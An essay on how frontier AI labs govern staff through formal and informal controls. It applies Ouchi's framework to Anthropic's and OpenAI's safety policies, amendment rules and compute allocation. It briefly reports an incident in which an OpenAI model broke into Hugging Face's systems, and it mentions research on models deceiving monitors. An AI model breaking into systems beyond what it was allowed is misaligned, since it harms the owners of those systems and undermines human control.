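# How AI research labs govern their staff's work through formal and informal controls

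## What formal and informal controls are, and why research is hard to control

Management control is the means an organisation uses to get its staff to work toward its aims. Accountants and organisation theorists developed the subject around factories, shops and hospitals. Much of it also applies to frontier labs, which are companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability. Parts of it fit these labs poorly because researchers usually know more about their own work than their managers do, much of what they try fails, and a few of their decisions could do harm far outside the company.

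A formal control is a written rule, approval, measurement or contract used to direct staff or to reward and punish them for what they did. An informal control works through selection, shared values, peer judgement and habit, without a written rule.

Anthropic has clear examples of both. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), or RSP, is its frontier safety framework, the published policy on how a lab assesses and limits severe risks from its models. Under the RSP, the company publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. In-house experts draft the report, and colleagues look for gaps in the method and evidence. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), who is responsible for carrying out the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what to do about the models as a result. This process is a formal control, and someone who took no part in it can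 check later whether each step happened.

The informal example is a talk that Dario Amodei, the chief executive, gives to the whole company at a biweekly meeting known as the "Dario Vision Quest", working from a three- or four-page document. He described the aim as holding the company together, so that everyone feels the mission and trusts that colleagues are there for the right reasons (Fortune, 2026). The talk need not include any instructions. Any effect would come later, when a researcher choosing between two ways of doing something picks the one that colleagues would respect.

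### Ouchi's two questions

The standard account of when each kind of control works comes from the management scholar William Ouchi's *A Conceptual Framework for the Design of Organizational Control Mechanisms* (1979). It begins with a company's parts division, where a purchasing department of 22 people bought about 100,000 different items a year from some 3,000 manufacturers. The warehouses that stored and shipped those items needed about 1,400 people, 150 of them managers. Ouchi asked why purchasing needed so little supervision when it looked like the harder job.

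Ouchi explained that purchasing agents put each part out to bid, so a supervisor could learn most of what he needed from the winning price. Warehouse work had no price, so foremen had to watch workers and compare what they saw with rules. The foremen's own work was too subtle to supervise that way, so it was easier to promote workers who already cared about the company's objectives. Ouchi called these three mechanisms markets, bureaucracies and clans. A clan is a group whose members share enough values to need little supervision.

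He then reduced the choice of control to two questions, because a manager can measure only what people do or what results from it. The first is whether the manager can measure the output, and the second is whether anyone knows which actions produce it. The possible answers form four cells, and the right-hand column of the table shows where four jobs from a frontier lab fall.

| Output measurable? | Method known? | Control that fits | Ouchi's example | Job in a frontier lab |
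|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Results or prescribed behaviour | Apollo Moon programme | None of these four |
| Yes | No | Results | Fashion boutique | Optimising training code |
| No | Yes | Prescribed behaviour | Tin-can plant | Running a standard evaluation |
| No | No | Shared values | Research laboratory | Exploratory alignment research; judging whether a model is safe to release |

A supervisor in the tin-can plant can tell that the cans are good without inspecting them, by checking that every worker and machine follows the right steps. Nobody can write the rules for being a good fashion buyer, but the shop can measure each buyer's sales, margins and markdowns. The Apollo engineers had both options, since they could specify each step and also see whether the capsule came back. They chose to monitor every step because even one failure was unacceptable.

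A research laboratory can't rely on rules or measured results to control its work, because no set of rules leads to a breakthrough and colleagues may take ten, twenty or even fifty years to recognise one. Instead, it hires people whose long training has already given them the right values, and reinforces those values through rituals such as rough questioning of newcomers in seminars, trips to professional meetings and papers in learned journals. Ouchi thought these rituals served a real purpose. He also warned that where nobody can measure reliably, a control system that relies on measurement will tend to reward "a narrow range of maladaptive behavior".

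Work that is hard to measure needs shared values, but the people doing it may not have them. Ouchi (1980) argued that clans are efficient where performance is ambiguous and people's goals largely agree, while markets can cope with differing goals as long as performance is clear. If goals diverge and nobody can measure performance, none of his mechanisms works well. That combination is a concern for a lab whose staff hold valuable equity, as discussed in the section on pay.

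Ouchi did not test his scheme. He had spent two years working with one parts division and reasoned the rest from illustrative cases, so the scheme is best read as a way of sorting jobs and a prediction about which controls will fail in each cell.

### The accounting version

Accounting researchers mostly use a finer classification, developed by Kenneth Merchant and Wim Van der Stede. *Results controls* hold people accountable for an outcome, such as meeting a target by a set date. *Action controls* govern what people do by blocking actions, reviewing them beforehand or checking them afterwards. An example is a rule that two people must approve access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). *Personnel controls* work through who is chosen for a job, how they are trained and what resources they have. *Cultural controls* work through shared norms and group rewards.

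Results and action controls are mostly formal, and personnel and cultural controls are mostly informal, but there are exceptions. For example, a group bonus is written into a contract, yet this literature counts it as a cultural control.

The sorting is useful because it connects each control to a reason people go wrong. They may not know what the organisation wants, may not want to do it, or may be unable to. A results target helps with direction and motivation but doesn't help someone who lacks the skill. A locked door deals only with motivation. Review before people act can help with all three, since a reviewer can explain what the lab wants, refuse a bad plan and catch an honest mistake. This may partly explain why lab policies so often include approval steps.

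Firms rarely rely on just one type of control. *Configurations of Control*, a study of 400 firms, found five common combinations, which it labelled simple, results, action, devolved and hybrid. A firm's age also seems to matter. In a literature review, van Deun and Corbey (2023) found heavy emphasis on cultural controls in newly founded organisations. OpenAI's recent history looks like a late example. When the engineer Calvin French-Owen, who left in mid-2025, joined the company, he asked about the next quarter's roadmap and learned that there wasn't one, but one existed by the time he wrote *Reflections on OpenAI* (French-Owen, 2025).

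### Four jobs in a lab

As with making tin cans, a reviewer can check a standard evaluation, a fixed set of tests for some dangerous capability, by whether the testers followed the method. The score isn't enough to judge their work by, because the lab wants to know the most that the model can do, and the score only shows what the testers managed to get out of it. For this reason, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, its account of how it meets Californian and European AI law, treats a one-time test as a lower bound on capability.

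In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year under its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). The policy's update log (Anthropic, 2026) lists the lapses it found. One round of evaluations finished three days after the three-month deadline. Some tests left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's ability, such as having it reason step by step or keeping the best of several attempts. Anthropic judged that the lapses posed minimal risk. A reviewer could find them by comparing the record with the procedure, without judging whether the model was dangerous.

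Optimising training code is like the boutique, in that results can be measured but no manual gives the steps. An engineer can show that a change trains the same model to the same quality in fewer hours of computing. A research lead therefore does better to set the target and leave the method to the engineer. The weakness is that the target can leave out things that matter. A change that saves a tenth of the computing but quietly breaks the logs will pass as a success until somebody needs them.

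Exploratory alignment research looks for ways to make models pursue the goals their developers intend, before anyone has a settled method. A negative result might mean a wasted quarter, or it might be the most useful thing the team learned all year, and nearby colleagues often can't tell which. French-Owen described the same uncertainty about OpenAI's research in general, where it was often unclear beforehand which ideas would prove fruitful.

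Some safety work is measurable, though. In February 2026 Anthropic set a goal of having, by 1 January 2027, an in-house method for finding jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model past its safeguards. The method had to do at least as well as all the participants in the company's bug bounty, which pays people who find jailbreaks. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), the company compared an automated system with the bounties it had run between April and September and counted the goal complete on 6 October.

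This is results control applied to safety research, and it seems to have worked. It depended on having an existing measure to beat, and a team studying whether a model conceals its real goals has no comparable measure.

Judging whether a model is safe to release is even harder. A release that causes no disaster is weak evidence of sound judgement, because a reckless guess would usually cause none either. No one has a complete method for making the decision. OpenAI sets levels of test performance in advance that indicate a model may have reached a capability threshold, but the final determination "reflects a holistic judgment" on all the evidence.

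Anthropic ran into the same limit in February 2026, when it was deciding whether its model Claude Opus 4.6 had crossed a threshold for automating AI research. It conceded that ruling this out required assessments "more subjective than we would like". By August the company was arguing its case claim by claim. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) calls it "unlikely" that the company's models have strong covert capabilities and "somewhat unlikely" that the training process produced a certain kind of hidden misalignment. A person chooses such words by judgment rather than measurement, and the check on that judgment is a colleague who is willing to say it is wrong.

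Labs add steps to the release process because, as with Apollo, one failure could do too much harm. But they can't specify the whole process, as the Apollo engineers could specify the whole path to the Moon and back. A lab can specify who drafts the assessment, who reads it and who signs it, but not how to infer from the evidence that a release is "safe enough". For that judgment, it depends on its staff being candid and wanting to hear bad news.

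### What outsiders can check

A serious drawback of relying on norms is that outsiders can't easily see them, as Ouchi recognized. A clan keeps its rules in stories and rituals, which take a newcomer years to learn. He described eager young managers who see no controls, install a bureaucracy and run into the existing controls. From outside, a lab whose norms have decayed looks much the same as one whose norms still work. Amodei believes that his staff trust one another's motives, and he may be right, but an auditor has no document to test that against.

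Norms can also go wrong slowly, because evaluation in a clan is subtle. Ouchi noted that the group can drift a long way off course before anyone corrects it. He thought that growth and turnover undermine shared goals, and so doubted that clans could be the main form of control in modern organisations. OpenAI grew from roughly 1,000 people to 3,000 in the year or so that French-Owen worked there, and by the end he had been there longer than about 70% of the staff. The section on professional norms considers whether hiring and training can maintain a safety culture through growth like that.

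Replacing norms with rules does little to solve the problem. Ouchi argues that close, explicit monitoring tends to offend people's sense of autonomy, and that staff who merely comply need even more monitoring. A lab can, however, write down its judgements so that other people can challenge them. Anthropic commits to sharing each final, unredacted Risk Report with at least 200 employees. OpenAI documents why it considers a model's risks acceptable, including the foreseeable conditions under which that justification might no longer hold. These practices don't prove that the 200 readers feel free to object, but they allow an outsider to ask whether any of them did and what happened as a result.

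### Who holds authority

Researchers have more authority than an organisation chart would suggest. At OpenAI, by French-Owen's account, a handful of people would start a project without asking permission, and a team would form around it if it showed promise. He called the individual researcher a "mini-executive", Gizmodo reported. This is one engineer's view of one lab, but it fits what Ouchi would expect where nobody can prescribe the method. Research leads also owe much of their standing to their ideas. French-Owen thought OpenAI had historically promoted people more for having good ideas and carrying them out than for skill at presentations or office politics.

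Safety and security teams assess risk, but their formal power varies a good deal. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group (SAG) reviews the evidence and advises leadership on safeguards and deployment. Anthropic's RSO approves relevant development and deployment decisions, reviews major contracts for consistency with the policy, oversees whether the work has enough resources, and rules on what the policy means. That is a lot of power for one person, particularly as the RSO is also one of the people who receive reports that the company has broken the policy.

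Lawyers have gained influence as frontier AI laws have arrived. OpenAI (2026) published its governance framework on 28 May with the stated purpose of explaining how its practices align with emerging legal requirements. Its legal department decides which changes to the document are necessary and oversees them.

The chief executive usually makes the largest decisions, and at Anthropic does so jointly with the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO). The board usually learns of them afterwards. At Anthropic, however, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) must both approve the Risk Report if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other developers' models pose much of the risk anyway. The LTBT's trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic and elect part of the company's board.

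How much power that gives the trustees is open to dispute. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed for its planned stock market listing, the trust generally elects and removes a majority of the directors, but a company owned by the founders has 50.1% of the votes on matters that go to stockholders generally. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) concluded from a close reading of the relevant parts that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

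OpenAI's equivalent is a board committee, the Safety and Security Committee. In 2024 OpenAI made it independent, with the right to be briefed by management on safety evaluations for major releases and to oversee launches together with the full board. In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit whose board the committee belongs to, described the committee's remit as safety and security practices across all of OpenAI, including the commercial company.

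### Four questions to ask of any control

Titles and committee names are a poor guide to how a control works. Four questions get further:

1. Who decides?
2. Who can override the decision?
3. What record does it leave?
4. What happens to someone who objects?

It helps to ask the first two questions together, because a group that only advises can look from outside like one that decides. An override can stop a release, as when a board blocks it, or allow one, as when a chief executive goes ahead over the safety team's objection. A lab may have either kind of override, both or neither. The important questions about the record are whether somebody wrote it at the time, whether it includes the dissent, and who may read it.

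For Anthropic's Risk Reports, most of the answers are written down. The chief executive and the RSO decide, and the board and the trust can refuse approval in the one case described above. The board and the trust also receive the report and the internal feedback on it. Staff who think the company has broken the policy can report it anonymously to a choice of recipients, including a board member if the complaint concerns the RSO, and Anthropic promises to protect them from retaliation. About once a year, an outside reviewer checks whether the company followed its main procedures, but not whether the decisions were good.

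Amodei's talks are harder to define precisely. He decides what goes into them, and the record is a document of a few pages. If an employee openly disagrees, the consequences depend on how the boss and several thousand colleagues react afterward.

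## Writing a safety policy that binds staff

A lab can answer those four questions in a written policy before anyone faces a hard decision. How firm the answers are depends on the drafter's decisions about what the policy covers, which tests for danger it uses, who owns it, how it can be amended and what the penalty is for breaking it.

A quick first check on any draft policy is to look at its verbs. In version 3.4 of the RSP, in force since 8 July 2026, Anthropic promises that it "will" maintain or improve its existing protections against the use of its models for chemical and biological weapons. It only expects to keep meeting the standard it recommends to the whole industry for those weapons, and it "would strongly consider" pausing development to make a model safer. An employee can cite the first statement to object that the company has broken its word, but the other two provide very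 little basis for such an objection.

### Which decisions it covers

What a safety policy covers depends first on how it defines harm. OpenAI's frontier safety framework, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), covers risks that could kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The Frontier Governance Framework, which OpenAI wrote for legal compliance, sets a much lower threshold of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident.

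The list of risks can also change between versions. OpenAI dropped persuasion from the Preparedness Framework in April 2025, saying it did not fit the definition of severe harm. In Fortune (2025), Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe suggested that the company might now see persuasion as a matter for regulators or for its ordinary usage rules. Thirteen months after the change, harmful manipulation returned as one of four risk categories in the governance framework, because the EU's code for AI developers requires it. The new coverage is thin, since OpenAI calls its approach exploratory and has not set risk tiers for manipulation, though it has for cyberattacks.

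The drafter must also decide when the policy applies. A rule about release does not cover a model that staff already use internally. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers changes to an existing model, such as publishing its weights, and agents that only OpenAI staff use, if those agents substantially advance the frontier. When it is unclear whether the framework covers a model, the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) decides. Without this provision, a team could rule that its own model falls outside the policy.

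### Fixed thresholds or case-by-case argument

A fixed threshold sets in advance which model ability triggers which duty. Its main attraction is that the company accepts the duty before it has a finished model and a launch date. The best evidence that this works is Anthropic's account of AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), the safeguards its policy required for models that might help people make chemical or biological weapons. To comply, Anthropic developed increasingly accurate classifiers, programs that screen users' requests and the model's answers, and it put the standard into effect in May 2025. This account is Anthropic's own, but the classifiers exist and other companies have built similar ones.

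Thresholds fail when nobody can tell whether a model has crossed them. Anthropic's models began to pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests were too weak to show that it was high. Anthropic supported a laboratory trial to find out, but such trials take so long that stronger models are available before the results are ready.

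Automated AI research has been even harder to define. Anthropic conceded that its threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize", and rewrote it in March 2025 and then in February, April and July 2026. A model now crosses the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five of theirs, or if the rate of AI progress doubles and the doubling plausibly owes much to automation. In Anthropic's worked example, computing grows threefold in a normal year and algorithms become three times as efficient, for a ninefold gain. Doubling the rate would fit two such years into one, for an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). The July revision added that the threshold is not crossed if AI tools merely offset a slowdown from other causes.

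A policy can instead require a written argument that the model is safe enough, without specifying the evidence in advance. Anthropic now recommends this to the industry in place of fixed lists of controls, which it found too rigid. OpenAI is moving the same way. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward).

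An argument can include evidence that nobody foresaw, but somebody has to judge how strong the argument must be, and Anthropic admits that developers may differ widely on this. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an online critique of the 2025 text, similarly objected that OpenAI generally hadn't stated what level of assurance its safeguards must reach, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment".

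In August 2026, OpenAI had to apply one of its strictest safety thresholds to a real model. Under its Preparedness Framework, a model is Critical in cybersecurity if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI must then halt further development until it has specified safeguards that meet the Critical standard. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out this level for Astra, an upcoming model. It paused only the internal work on Astra that did not yet meet its new security controls. By 1 September, OpenAI had confirmed the Critical rating and judged its safeguards sufficient for release, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026).

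It is hard to say whether OpenAI kept to its rule. The company could argue that it specified the new controls by announcing them, and the framework has no rule about where the specification must appear or who approves it. OpenAI had also written in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical. It was still rewriting the document on 18 August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

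The threshold did have some effect. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that after 7 August the company extended its monitoring to all use of Astra with tools. OpenAI estimated that its monitoring used roughly 20% as much computing as the activity being monitored. A two-week pause in some training is weaker evidence, because it followed a separate incident in which another OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

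A drafter can combine the two methods by using the threshold to trigger a deadline and the argument to settle the decision. When a test result passes a set level, a named person must submit a written argument by a set date, and the model's access stays as it is until someone accepts the argument. The deadline has to be realistic. Anthropic began with a full round of tests every three months but found that its teams were sacrificing quality for frequency, so in 2024 it changed the interval to six months.

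### Who is responsible

Anthropic gives the job of overseeing its safety policy to one post, the Responsible Scaling Officer. OpenAI divides the job between its Safety Advisory Group (SAG) and the head of its safety organisation, who together oversee the Preparedness Framework, and the chief executive or a chosen delegate, who makes the final decisions and must provide the resources. The chief executive or delegate also appoints the SAG's chair and its members, who serve one-year terms, and can decide without the group, which in OpenAI's words cannot "filibuster". It is therefore fairly clear who decides, but the advisers depend on that person for their seats.

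Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is vaguer. Under the February 2025 version, plans for handling a dangerous capability went to suitable governance bodies, and the framework listed three councils as examples. An engineer who wanted to contest a plan would first have to find out which body had it.

A policy that gives duties to a team risks leaving them unassigned if the team is disbanded. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) covers a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July. OpenAI says the team still exists. The company's governance framework lists the Head of Preparedness among the people who may propose changes to it. Whichever account is right, a policy needs a rule for who inherits a duty after a reorganisation.

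The law has also given compliance duties to companies within OpenAI. OpenAI OpCo LLC is responsible for complying with the Californian law and OpenAI Ireland Limited with the European code. This gives regulators a company to hold liable, but it doesn't help a researcher who needs a quick decision.

### Who may change it

The three texts differ most on amendment.

| Framework | Who proposes a change | Who decides | When the public learns of it |
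|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's RSP, version 3.4 | Chief executive and RSO | Board, after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) | On or before the day it takes effect |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Open; the SAG reviews proposals | Chief executive or a delegate; the board may reverse the decision | No deadline |
| OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework | The SAG, six named posts or groups | The legal department decides which updates are necessary; two boards receive material ones for oversight | Within 30 days after a material update |

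Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the person in charge of launches can also rewrite the policy that restricts them, unless the board steps in. Anthropic's rule is stronger because its board must approve changes first, though its Long-Term Benefit Trust only has a right to be consulted.

Board approval has not made the RSP hard to change. Anthropic issued five versions between 24 February and 8 July 2026. Some changes tightened it, such as one in April that let the trust demand an outside review of a Risk Report and approve the reviewer. A change in July weakened a commitment to staff. Version 3.0 gave unredacted Risk Reports to all staff with regular clearance, but Anthropic now promises them only to at least 200 employees. It said it needed to keep very sensitive information in fewer hands as the company grows.

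Anyone auditing a policy should compare the date of each change with what the company was about to do. On 14 May 2025 Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard, which took effect later that month, so that it no longer required protection against any sophisticated insiders. Previously the standard had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders whom a state had compromised. Anthropic reasoned that the dangers in question did not depend much on the few employees who might be able to steal a model. That may well be correct, but the timing is a reason to examine the change closely.

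### The RSP's change from version 2.2 to version 3.0

The largest amendment, version 3.0, came on 24 February 2026. Until then, Anthropic had described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Version 3.0 removed that language and separated what Anthropic plans to do regardless of other companies from what it thinks every frontier developer should do.

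| Subject | Version 2.2 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping if safeguards fall short | Commitment, with an exception for rivals' conduct | No general commitment; Anthropic promises to delay only in certain situations that depend on rivals |
| Security against theft by states | Required at a higher capability level | Recommendation to the industry |
| Written case on misalignment risk | Required once a model can do an entry-level researcher's work | Recommendation to the industry, at a higher threshold |
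| Existing ASL-3 protections | Commitment | Commitment |
| Future safety projects | Broad standards, mostly undefined | Specific public goals that Anthropic grades itself on |
| Published account of overall risk | No regular report | Commitment to a Risk Report every three to six months |

Anthropic calls the goals "nonbinding but publicly-declared". By April 2026 it had met two of them by starting research projects on unconventional security methods and completing an internal report on its data retention policies. Meeting these goals did not require Anthropic to hold back a model, so it is weak evidence of what the company would do if a goal conflicted with a launch.

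In the case of the misalignment row, Anthropic removed the threshold for the written case only two weeks after hesitantly finding that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it. However, Anthropic had already published a report on the risk of sabotage by that model, as it had promised to do whether or not the model crossed the threshold.

Anthropic's main argument for the change is that the total risk from AI depends on every developer. If one company stops to build safeguards and the others carry on, the least careful companies determine the pace of development, and the company that stopped loses its ability to do useful safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen but thought it likely enough to plan for.

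Anthropic also said that some of the safeguards at higher levels may be impossible for any company to implement alone. A RAND report described the security needed against the most capable state attackers as "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined its later levels loosely enough to meet them easily, but it rejected that as contrary to the spirit of the policy.

Williams and Freund mention a further justification in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the research group GovAI. If crossing a threshold places enormous burdens on the company, the company has a reason not to admit that a model has crossed it.

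The critics reply that people had acted on the promise. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, wrote that the change broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. He was writing about people in general, but staff are probably the clearest case. Someone may have joined Anthropic, or turned down a job elsewhere, because the company had promised not to build what it couldn't make safe, and that person can't get those years back if the company replaces its policy.

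Anthropic has a partial answer, because the promise always had an exception, which Williams and Freund traced through the footnotes. In the first version, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency. From the second version on, it could also do so if a rival had passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. Williams and Freund also found that Anthropic had given the impression of a binding promise and had not corrected people who took it that way. A policy should state any exception that can cancel its main rule in the same sentence as the rule.

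The change of starting point probably matters more to staff than the lost promise. Under the old policy, Anthropic started with demanding safeguards and needed a reason to lower them. It now starts with more modest ones and doesn't have to raise them without evidence about its rivals. A researcher who thinks a model is too dangerous has to make the case for stopping, whereas before they could ask the company to justify going ahead.

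Williams and Freund disliked the new version at first, but their opinion of it improved. They doubted that Anthropic would ever have paused, and preferred an honest policy to a promise the company wouldn't keep. That is a reasonable defence of the rewrite, but it also implies that the old policy had misled people for some time.

### When a rival behaves badly

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has included a version of this exception since 2025. If another developer releases a system at the High or Critical level without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements in that area. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It must also judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, acknowledge the change publicly, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support that claim.

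Before another company makes a reckless release, OpenAI commits to safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk. Afterwards, it measures itself partly against the worst-behaved company in the field. Its reasoning is similar to Anthropic's, that a reckless release raises the danger for everyone and limits how much one lab's safeguards can achieve. The same objection also applies, because people who took jobs under the original standard could lose it through another company's conduct.

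OpenAI's exception is better drafted than Anthropic's old footnote in two respects. It applies only after a rival has released something, and OpenAI must announce when it uses it. But the test of overall risk gets easier to pass as the world gets more dangerous, because a second unguarded model adds less risk once one is widely available. OpenAI could also relax its safeguards without invoking the exception. When the SAG judges whether safeguards are sufficient for any deployment, it already considers the risk from other companies' models, and that part of the framework does not require OpenAI to announce this.

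In the February 2025 version of its framework, Google DeepMind warned more generally that its adoption of the measures might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones.

Anthropic's current policy also becomes stricter under either of two conditions. If the company has a clear lead with a highly capable model, or if all its leading rivals can show strong safety measures, it will delay its work until it meets the relevant standard. Anthropic admits it will often lack the information to know whether either condition holds.

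### What a breach costs

The labs set no fixed internal penalty for a breach. Anthropic promises to investigate reports that it has broken the RSP and to update the board on them quarterly. Anthropic and OpenAI both promise "appropriate and proportional corrective action". Neither specifies a consequence for an executive who approves a model without the required assessment.

To its credit, Anthropic published its lapses from the first year of its safety policy, and it then changed the rules. It had finished one round of tests late, and the new policy doubled the interval between rounds. The longer interval may improve the tests, but Anthropic responded to a missed deadline by giving itself more time.

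A safety commitment that a lab could once have ignored with only some embarrassment can now be a legal duty. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025, known as SB 53, requires large frontier developers to write a safety framework, publish it and comply with it. A developer that makes a material change must publish the new text and its reasons within 30 days. Failing to follow its own framework is a violation, and the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

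The EU's Code of Practice gives developers a way to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. A company that signs its safety chapter commits to writing a framework, carrying it out and giving it to the EU's AI Office. OpenAI's governance framework is the public summary of the company's version. OpenAI commits to reviewing the framework at least once a year and to planning how to correct any departure from the code that it finds. It also commits not to deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels.

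Under these laws, the developer writes most of the promises it can be held to, which gives its lawyers a reason to keep them modest. Both labs have also separated their legal documents from their more ambitious ones. Anthropic calls the RSP voluntary and deals with statutes in a separate compliance framework. OpenAI reserves the Preparedness Framework for practices that may go beyond the law. A lab could argue that only the compliance document is enforceable, but OpenAI would find this harder because its governance framework refers readers to the Preparedness Framework for details of who decides on deployment.

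A million dollars is also little next to the cost of delaying a frontier model, and a lawsuit may worry executives more. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that Attorney General Rob Bonta called the Hugging Face breach one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", and accused the company of putting growth ahead of safety. His quoted remarks concern OpenAI's conduct and culture, not any particular clause of a framework.

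### How a weak policy reads

A safety policy can sound responsible but be impossible to break, as in this invented clause: "We will apply appropriate safeguards to highly capable models in a timely manner, and may revise this policy as our understanding evolves." The clause makes no particular person responsible and sets no deadline, and the team that built the model can decide whether it is "highly capable". Anyone who finds the clause inconvenient can revise it on the grounds that their understanding has evolved.

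A binding version is longer and less pleasant to read:

> When a model exceeds the agreed test score, the head of safeguards has 14 days to give the RSO a written case that the remaining risk is acceptable. Nobody may widen access to the model until the RSO has signed that case. Only the board may relax this rule, and it must publish its reasons first. The change will not apply to any model already under review.

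A lab is most likely to resist the last sentence, which stops the company from changing a rule because of a model that has just triggered it.

Published frameworks fall between these two. OpenAI promises to "review and potentially update" the Preparedness Framework at least once a year, which it can do without changing the text. Anthropic's framework requires it to publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that a model it uses internally could pose significantly greater risks, of certain kinds, than those it has already analysed in public. But the 30 days begin with Anthropic's determination, so a slow determination postpones the deadline. Counting the 30 days from the test result would prevent this.

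## Deciding which research gets compute and people

A lab can fully follow its safety policy and still do little safety research if its researchers can't get enough compute, meaning time on the specialised chips that train and run models. A manager can stall a project without forbidding it by giving it few chips, no new hires and lower priority than the next launch. The researcher may then work on it for a year without reaching the experiment that would settle the question.

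Steering research through compute queues is hard to audit because a job that waits three weeks may leave only a log entry, while a refusal under a written policy usually has a date and a name on it.

### How training teams divide the work

Labs keep their team structures secret, so much of what outsiders know comes from insiders. Interconnects' *Managing frontier model training organizations (or teams)* draws partly on off-the-record conversations with leaders of frontier labs, which outsiders can't check. According to the article, the two main stages of training run on different schedules. Pre-training, in which a model learns from a vast body of data, happens in a few very large runs a year. Post-training, which shapes the model's skills and behaviour, can take in improvements almost continuously.

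A few people make the final decisions about the design and data for a pre-training run, and according to Interconnects, a lab probably cannot enlarge that group. A safety researcher who wants to keep some dangerous material out of the training data has to persuade them before the run begins. Otherwise the proposal has to wait months for the next run, even if no one rejected it.

According to the same account, long-term research works best in separate teams because the people building the next model or two would never give it priority. Separation protects this research from the launch schedule, but probably also leaves it further from the people who control the most chips.

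The team behind Tülu 3, a smaller post-training project at the research institute Ai2 in 2024, reported its own compute use. It used between 100 and 600 chips at a time for four to five months. At least 80% of its experiments ran on a small model, normally with 8 or 32 chips for less than a day, so each typically used under 32 chip-days. The team made only a handful of runs on the largest model, which each took 256 chips for several days. Even a two-day run would use 512 chip-days, more than 16 times as much.

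Whoever assigns a lab's few large runs decides which ideas it tests at full size. This matters less where small experiments predict the results of large ones, as Interconnects found they usually do in post-training. But some questions, such as whether a model can deceive its monitors, may not arise at all in a small model.

### Who settles competing claims

The frameworks at OpenAI and Anthropic assign someone to ensure that safety work has enough resources, but someone still has to decide how much is enough and which other project loses compute to provide it.

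Insiders describe a less orderly process. Interconnects reports that leaders can move resources to their priorities but rely on the people training the models to tell them whether the move is working. It warns that a lab will fail if senior directors can hold up a release until it includes their own teams' results. Such bargaining could hurt a safety team, which may have nothing the product needs.

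A company's leaders can also redirect all its staff at once. In December 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, declared a "code red" to improve ChatGPT. According to *AI Roundup 147*, the company reportedly shelved work on advertising, shopping agents and a personal assistant, held daily calls and moved staff temporarily between teams. Anyone working on shopping agents could tell that the company's priority was ChatGPT, even though their research was not forbidden.

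One remedy is to reserve a share of compute for safety research. The argument for this follows from Ouchi's scheme, since exploratory alignment research has no reliable measure of output and will tend to get less compute when managers compare projects by measured gains. But reserved chips may sit idle or go to weak projects while better ones wait, and a lab could meet any quota by relabelling ordinary work as safety. A fair compromise is to reserve a minimum and let other teams borrow whatever is unused, provided the safety researchers can reclaim it quickly.

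### The superalignment pledge

In July 2023, OpenAI promised to reserve 20% of the compute it had secured by then for a new superalignment team, to be used over four years. The team, led by chief scientist Ilya Sutskever and researcher Jan Leike, was to work out within that time how to control AI systems much more intelligent than people.

The words "secured to date" were important because they fixed the amount of compute while the company kept growing. Suppose that OpenAI's total compute tripled each year, the growth that Anthropic treats as normal in its worked example for the RSP. If the total was 1 unit in 2023, the team's allocation would stay at 0.2 units while the total rose to 3 in 2024.

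| July of | Total compute | The team's 0.2 as a share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 1 | 20% |
| 2024 | 3 | 6.7% |
| 2025 | 9 | 2.2% |
| 2026 | 27 | 0.7% |
| 2027 | 81 | 0.2% |

The generous reading is that the team can use a fifth of the 2023 chips throughout. If the pledge instead meant a fixed amount of computing, equal to a fifth of one year's computing at the 2023 level and spread evenly over four years, the share after two years would be 0.05 ÷ 9, or about 0.6%.

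At that rate of growth, the pledged compute would still have been about 8% of the total in May 2024, ten months after the promise, so the shrinking share does not explain what went wrong. Fortune reported that month, citing unnamed people familiar with the team, that it had never received anything close to the promised compute and that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. Leike wrote on leaving that the team had sometimes struggled for compute. He also complained that safety culture and processes had "taken a backseat to shiny products", as quoted in Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024).

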